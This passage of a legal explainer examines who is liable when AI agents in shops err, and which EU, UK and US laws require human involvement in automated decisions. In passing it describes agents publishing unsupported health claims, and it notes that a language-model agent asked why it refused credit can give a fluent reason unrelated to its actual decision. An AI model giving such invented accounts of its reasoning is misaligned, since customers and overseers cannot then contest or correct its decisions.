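Checking each phrase separately would take about 667 hours, at ten minutes per phrase. The shop should instead remove both phrases from all the listings at once, because the agent had no evidence for any of them. An employee with the laboratory reports could then check the 60 teas and drinks in ten hours and restore the claims that the evidence supports. Products such as kettles can't support immunity, so their listings don't need this check.

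Removing the phrases doesn't undo the violation, but a quick correction means fewer customers rely on them. If an employee had approved the original batch, the shop would have been just as responsible, and a regulator could ask why the employee let the claims through.

### California's rule on autonomous AI

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*. They can still dispute that the AI caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable, and can present evidence that someone else was partly at fault, according to GovBuddy's *AB 316*.

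Baker Botts calls the ban in AB 316 "narrow but targeted". Suppose a shop's agent describes a glass kettle as safe for gas hobs, and the kettle shatters and burns a customer. The shop can't argue in its defence that the agent wrote the description on its own, but it can argue that the customer dropped the kettle or that the error was in the manufacturer's data sheet. The customer still has to prove a legal claim, such as negligence, because AB 316 removes a defence without creating a new right to sue.

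In such a case, a record that an employee checked the sentence against the data sheet is evidence that the shop took care. Approval can also count against the shop, since a record that the employee approved 200 listings in 12 minutes is evidence of carelessness. If no one approved the listing, the dispute will probably depend on how the shop tested and limited the agent.

### The EU's new product liability rules

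The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It excludes purely financial loss and damage to property used only for business. The burned customer could claim for the injury and a ruined carpet. Moffatt couldn't have used it to recover the cost of a flight, and a café whose agent bought 3,000 gloves couldn't use it to sue the agent's vendor. Most of the agents' mistakes in the shop experiments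 cost only money, so the directive doesn't cover them.

The manufacturer is the main defendant, but a shop can be liable instead. A shop that sells a kettle under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, and one that brings it in from outside the EU is liable as the importer. An ordinary retailer can become liable if the injured person can't identify a responsible company in the EU and the retailer fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. An online marketplace can be liable in the same way if it presents a product in a way that would make an average consumer think the marketplace itself supplies it.

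Courts consider how a product is presented when they decide whether it is defective. An agent's false description might therefore make a sound kettle legally defective, although nobody has yet tested this under the new rules. Human approval would be no defence, because liability for defective products doesn't depend on whether anyone took care. Negligence claims still fall under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims against AI users easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

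### Who pays in practice

A customer usually claims against the retailer first, and the retailer tries to recover the money from someone else, which contracts make difficult. Morgan Lewis' *Agentic AI* notes that retailers mostly turn on AI features in software they already use instead of hiring a vendor to build their own. A small shop that does this accepts the vendor's standard terms.

Those terms typically limit what the vendor pays. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms, for example, capped each side's liability at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, with some exceptions. OpenAI's business terms had a similar cap. If a shop paid $100 a month for its agent and lost $100,000 because the agent published false health claims, it could recover at most $1,200 from the vendor, even if it could show that the vendor was at fault. Both companies also promised to defend business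 customers against certain copyright claims, but that promise wouldn't cover false health claims.

Anthropic's terms also made the customer responsible for deciding whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The vendor can therefore point to this clause if the shop had no approval step, or blame the employee who missed the error if it had one.

Marketplaces also pass responsibility to their sellers. Under Amazon's agreement, sellers are responsible for anything done with their account passwords, including changes made by a repricer or agent they have connected. They must also compensate Amazon for claims over their products and the content they supply. Customers can sometimes sue the marketplace itself. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeal court held that Amazon could be liable for a defective laptop battery that another company had sold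 on its site. Amazon can then try to recover the money from the seller.

A few marketplaces do require human approval in their terms. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has banned AI agents that place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. A shop whose agent buys stock on eBay without the required review could lose its account, even if every purchase was sensible.

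Insurance may not cover a business for its agent's mistakes. A general liability policy covers injuries, property damage and certain wrongs in advertising, such as defamation, but usually not a refund that an agent promised or a contract that the agent shouldn't have made. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes all three kinds of harm, while CG 40 48 excludes only advertising wrongs. For professional and directors' liability policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a still wider exclusion that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI.

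Amazon requires US sellers with more than $10,000 in monthly sales to carry $1 million of liability insurance. Under these clauses, that insurance might not cover a claim over the glass kettle, because an agent wrote the sentence about gas hobs. The seller should check the policy for the form number before letting an agent publish safety claims.

Some insurers sell cover for AI errors. A policy that the start-up Armilla launched at Lloyd's of London in 2025 pays if an AI system performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. If a chatbot was right 95 percent of the time at first and later only 85 percent, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. The firm would still bear any loss from a false answer within the expected 5 percent.

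A firm must also describe its approval process accurately when it applies for insurance. In 2022, Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy, alleging that the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication (a second check at login). The customer agreed to the cancellation. A shop runs the same risk if it tells its insurer that an employee reviews every AI-written claim when the employee approves most of them unread.

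## Decisions the law keeps for people

Liability law mostly leaves a firm free to decide who approves what, as long as it pays for the mistakes. A smaller group of laws requires a human to take part in certain decisions, however accurate the software is. Nearly all of these decisions are about individuals, such as refusing someone credit or a job. Sometimes a human has to take part before the decision takes effect, but more often the person affected can ask for a human to reconsider it afterwards.

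### Solely automated decisions in the EU

The best-known of these rules is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) read this right as a ban in principle, which a firm can break even if nobody complains.

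Cancelling someone's contract has a legal effect. The GDPR's examples of decisions with similarly significant effects are automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. Refusing a shopper a 10 percent discount code would normally be too minor to count.

Software may still decide alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person has the right to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

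Suppose a kitchenware shop lets customers pay for a €600 mixer in twelve instalments, and an agent checks each applicant. A refusal falls under Article 22, but the shop can argue that the contract exception applies because customers at an online checkout need an immediate answer. The agent could then refuse applicants without prior approval, as long as they can reach an employee with the power to change the answer. Employees would review refusals afterwards, and only when customers ask. If the agent refuses 200 people a month and ten of them ask for a review, at 20 minutes each the reviews would take less than three and a half hours. Approving all 200 refusals in advance would take about 67 hours.

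### When a flag counts as the decision

The *SCHUFA* case shows why having an employee make the final decision may not be enough for a firm to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked SCHUFA to disclose and delete data about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank decided. According to Noguera's introductory note to the judgment, a bank employee did make the final decision.

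The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling is based on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The same score could therefore count as a decision at a lender that follows it automatically, but only as advice at one that weighs it against other evidence.

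A flag can become a decision in the same way. Suppose a marketplace's software flags 400 sellers' accounts a month for suspected fraud, and staff close 398 of them. *SCHUFA* involved two companies, so it doesn't settle what happens when one company both produces the flag and acts on it. But the marketplace would struggle to show that its staff decided anything if they closed each account within seconds. The 99.5 percent agreement rate doesn't by itself show whether staff checked anything, so the marketplace needs records of what they looked at and why they left the other two accounts open.

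In *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information applied the ruling to AI that sorts job applications before a person sees them. The commissioner requires the person who decides to have the expertise and time to question the software's proposal, and to be able to override it.

Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes a Dutch case involving four Uber drivers whose accounts the company deactivated after its systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber hadn't demonstrated meaningful human intervention. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

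### Fraud checks, hiring and dismissal

Blocking one suspicious order for a kettle probably doesn't affect the customer enough to fall under Article 22, because they can buy one elsewhere. Shared fraud scores are more likely to fall under it. If a payment company sells its scores to thousands of shops, and nearly all of them refuse instalments to anyone with a low score, the company is in much the same position as SCHUFA. The GDPR recognises that national law may authorise automated fraud monitoring, so what is allowed can differ between countries.

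In hiring, a firm can easily place human review too late in the process. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, an agent selects 20, and a manager reads those 20 applications carefully and chooses one. The manager took a real part in deciding among the 20, but the agent alone rejected the other 280. Reviewing those 280 for three minutes each would take 14 hours. A firm could reduce that time with a simple requirement that software can check and the firm can justify, such as a forklift licence, but rejecting people automatically on that basis is still an automated decision and would need one of the three exceptions.

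A dismissal clearly has a legal effect, so the human review of the Andon Market agent's recommendation to dismiss a worker would have satisfied Article 22 only if the reviewers had really been able to reject it.

The EU has a stricter rule for people who work through platforms such as delivery apps. The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The directive gave member states until December 2, 2026, to put this into national law. Unlike Article 22, the rule has no exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract or that the worker has consented to. It is the closest EU law comes to requiring human approval before an ordinary commercial decision takes effect.

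### Explaining an automated refusal

People can't contest a decision effectively if they don't know how the software reached it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that her credit wasn't good enough. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good.

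Under the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), such a customer can demand that the company describe the procedure it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

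A language-model agent makes credit refusals harder to explain. If a shop asks its agent why it refused a customer instalments, the agent can give a fluent reason that had little to do with the refusal. It may also decide differently if it assesses the same application again. The shop can avoid both problems by having the agent collect the documents and using a fixed scoring rule to make the credit decision. An employee can then rerun the rule with one fewer missed payment and tell the customer whether they would have been approved.

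The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 by turning it from a right into a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, a company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Researchers cited by Turki argue that this change would have strengthened Uber's position.

The change is far from certain. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. Member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). In *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate. In the meantime, the existing Article 22 applies.

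### Removed listings and closed seller accounts

The GDPR protects a seller who trades under her own name but not a limited company. The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 17, 2024, protects both. It covers services that host other people's content, including marketplaces.

If a marketplace removes a listing, lowers it in search results, withholds payments or closes an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms, Article 17 requires it to give the seller specific reasons. These must include the facts it relied on, the law or term the seller allegedly broke, and whether software detected the problem or made the decision. The marketplace must send them by the time the restriction begins. It doesn't have to explain restrictions on deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, such as spam.

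Under Article 20, the seller then has at least six months to complain for free. The marketplace can't resolve the complaint by software alone, and qualified staff must supervise. Platforms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in annual turnover are generally exempt from the complaints rule, but they still have to give reasons.

The act therefore lets software take a product down without approval and requires a person's involvement only if the seller objects. Amazon reportedly removed one European seller's product because of brand names that Amazon's own AI had added to the title. Under the act, that seller would be entitled to know which words caused the removal and to have qualified staff involved in answering a complaint. A person who compares the old and new titles should see the mistake quickly, but the product stays off sale in the meantime, and the act sets no fixed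 deadline for an answer.

The AI's original change to the title probably doesn't trigger these duties, because rewording a listing doesn't hide it, demote it or stop payment. EU law therefore gives the seller a complaint process that involves a person for the consequence of the rewrite, but not for the rewrite itself.

### The UK, California and Colorado

Britain, California and Colorado also regulate automated decisions about people, and the EU has a separate law on AI systems. The table shows where these laws stood in early December 2026.

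| Rule | Status | When it applies | What a person has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force, with changes under negotiation | Software alone makes a decision with a significant effect | Take a meaningful part, or reconsider on request under some exceptions |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 5, 2026 | Software alone makes a decision with a significant effect | Reconsider on request, with stricter limits for sensitive data |
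| California's privacy rules | Duties begin January 1, 2027 | Software replaces human decision-making in areas such as jobs and lending | Usually nothing in advance, but people can opt out or, in some cases, appeal to a person |
| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Due to begin January 1, 2027 | Software materially influences a decision in areas such as jobs and lending | Review the decision in certain cases |
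| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies to hiring and credit systems from December 2, 2027 | A firm uses a system that the act lists as high-risk | Be able to supervise, override and stop the system |

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. A British shop no longer needs to prove that an automatic credit refusal was necessary for a contract, but it must tell customers about the decision and let them respond to it, contest it and get a person to intervene.

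The old restrictions largely still apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. If a CV explains that an applicant has a gap in employment because of illness, an agent that rejects the applicant partly because of that gap may be using health data. The firm would then need the applicant's explicit consent or a specific legal ground. A firm whose software reads whole CVs can therefore trigger these restrictions unintentionally.

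The British law defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement" but leaves the details to regulators and ministers. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, consulted on draft guidance in 2026, and its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply the idea inconsistently. For hiring, Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* advises that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

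California defines human involvement more precisely. The definition, as quoted by Faegre Drinker (2025), requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the software hasn't replaced human decision-making and the rules on automated decisions don't apply. An employee who approves a credit refusal without opening the file would fail the second condition.

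California's rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment, contract work and health care, according to StateScoop. Businesses must explain in advance their use of software in these decisions and let people opt out, though in some cases they can offer an appeal to a person instead. *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025), from the state's privacy regulator, the CPPA, confirms that the rules start on January 1, 2027. Many small businesses are exempt because California's privacy law mainly covers businesses with revenue above about $26.6 million or personal data on at least 100,000 consumers or households.

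Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the governor signed the new law on May 14, 2026, and that it will take effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The new law covers tools that process personal data and influence decisions on matters such as jobs, loans, insurance and housing, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026).

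Adding a human approver can take an AI agent outside California's rules, but probably not Colorado's. Suppose an agent ranks job applicants, and a manager studies the ranking and the applications before choosing someone. In California, the manager's work can be enough to take the ranking software outside the rules. In Colorado, the ranking may still have materially influenced the choice, so the firm probably owes the applicants notice and the other protections even though a person decided.

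### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates the system as well as the individual decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, helping decide whom to promote or dismiss, and assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Software that detects financial fraud is exempt from the credit category.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override the output, and stop the system. A separate article requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

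Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A firm could comply by letting a credit system run while a trained employee monitors its results and can stop it. The firm would still have to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR for each refusal. The two rules protect against different failures, since a supervisor may notice that refusals have doubled but never hear from a customer whose record is wrong.

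These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the amending regulation came into force on July 27, 2026. The duties for the listed uses, including hiring and credit, now begin on December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

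### A reason that doesn't depend on error rates

These laws may do more than prevent mistakes. A person who loses a job or a source of income may also want to tell somebody what the record leaves out, hear a reason, and know who is answerable for the decision. On this view, Uber wronged the three drivers by closing their accounts without hearing them, even if some of them had committed fraud. If the laws existed only to prevent mistakes, a firm could argue that they will become pointless once software makes fewer mistakes than people do. That argument already has some force, because approvers often miss errors.

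Aziz Huq, an American law professor, disputes this in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers several grounds for such a right, including accuracy, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, and the need to treat each case individually, and concludes that none of them justifies a general right. He argues that software can accept corrections and new evidence, and that human officials often give poor reasons or none. Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

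He writes about decisions by governments, which can imprison people or take away their benefits. If people have no general right to a human decision in those cases, it is hard to see why customers should have one when a shop refuses to let them pay for a mixer in instalments.

One reply is that calibration describes a group. Suppose perfectly calibrated scores give each of 1,000 applicants a 30 percent risk of not paying. A shop that refuses them all turns away 700 people who would have paid. One of them may have missed a payment because she was in hospital, and it doesn't help her that the scores are right on average. Huq could answer that better software would ask about the hospital stay, so this reply is still partly about accuracy.

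In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), which is mainly about criminal courts, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that people who judge others in a democracy should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves. A manager who dismisses an employee knows what losing a job would mean and could be dismissed too, but software faces no such risk, and improving it wouldn't change that. How much this matters outside a courtroom is debatable, and someone who only wants a quick answer about a phone contract may not care at all.

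The argument from answerability is more convincing as a case for letting people reach a human than for having a human approve every decision. An employee who clicks "approve" on 200 refusals hasn't heard from any of the applicants, who don't know that the employee exists. A customer gets a hearing by speaking to someone who has the file and the power to change the decision. But this right mainly helps people who know about it and have the time and confidence to use it. A firm can reduce that problem by putting the contact details in the refusal.

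### Why most catalogue and stock decisions fall outside

The GDPR and the British, Californian and Colorado rules apply only to decisions about a person that use personal data. An agent isn't making such a decision when it reads "s/s" as stainless steel, puts a kettle in a category, rewrites its title or orders 300 more. The same is true of a repricer that checks 10,000 products every 15 minutes, as long as it charges every customer the same price. The AI Act doesn't list any of these tasks as high-risk either. The shop can have good reasons to require approval for a health claim or a large order, but these laws don't require it.

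The Digital Services Act requires a service that hosts other people's content to give a statement of reasons when it restricts their product listings. This requirement doesn't apply to a shop that removes its own product from its own website.

A catalogue or stock decision can still become a decision about a person if the agent uses personal data:

- Personalised prices are usually too minor for Article 22. But European regulators have advised that a price based on personal data can have a significant effect if it is so high that it effectively bars someone from a product or service.
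- A marketplace's decision to remove all of one sole trader's listings can cut off that person's income, although each removal looks like ordinary catalogue work.
- An agent that forecasts Saturday's sales can order stock without involving these laws. If it also uses the forecast and each employee's sales record to decide whose hours to cut, several of them may apply.

A shop can separate these cases by limiting the data its agent can access. An agent that writes listings and orders stock doesn't need customers' purchase histories or employees' records. Without that data, it can't easily end up making decisions about people, and the shop doesn't have to check every task to see whether the law requires a human.
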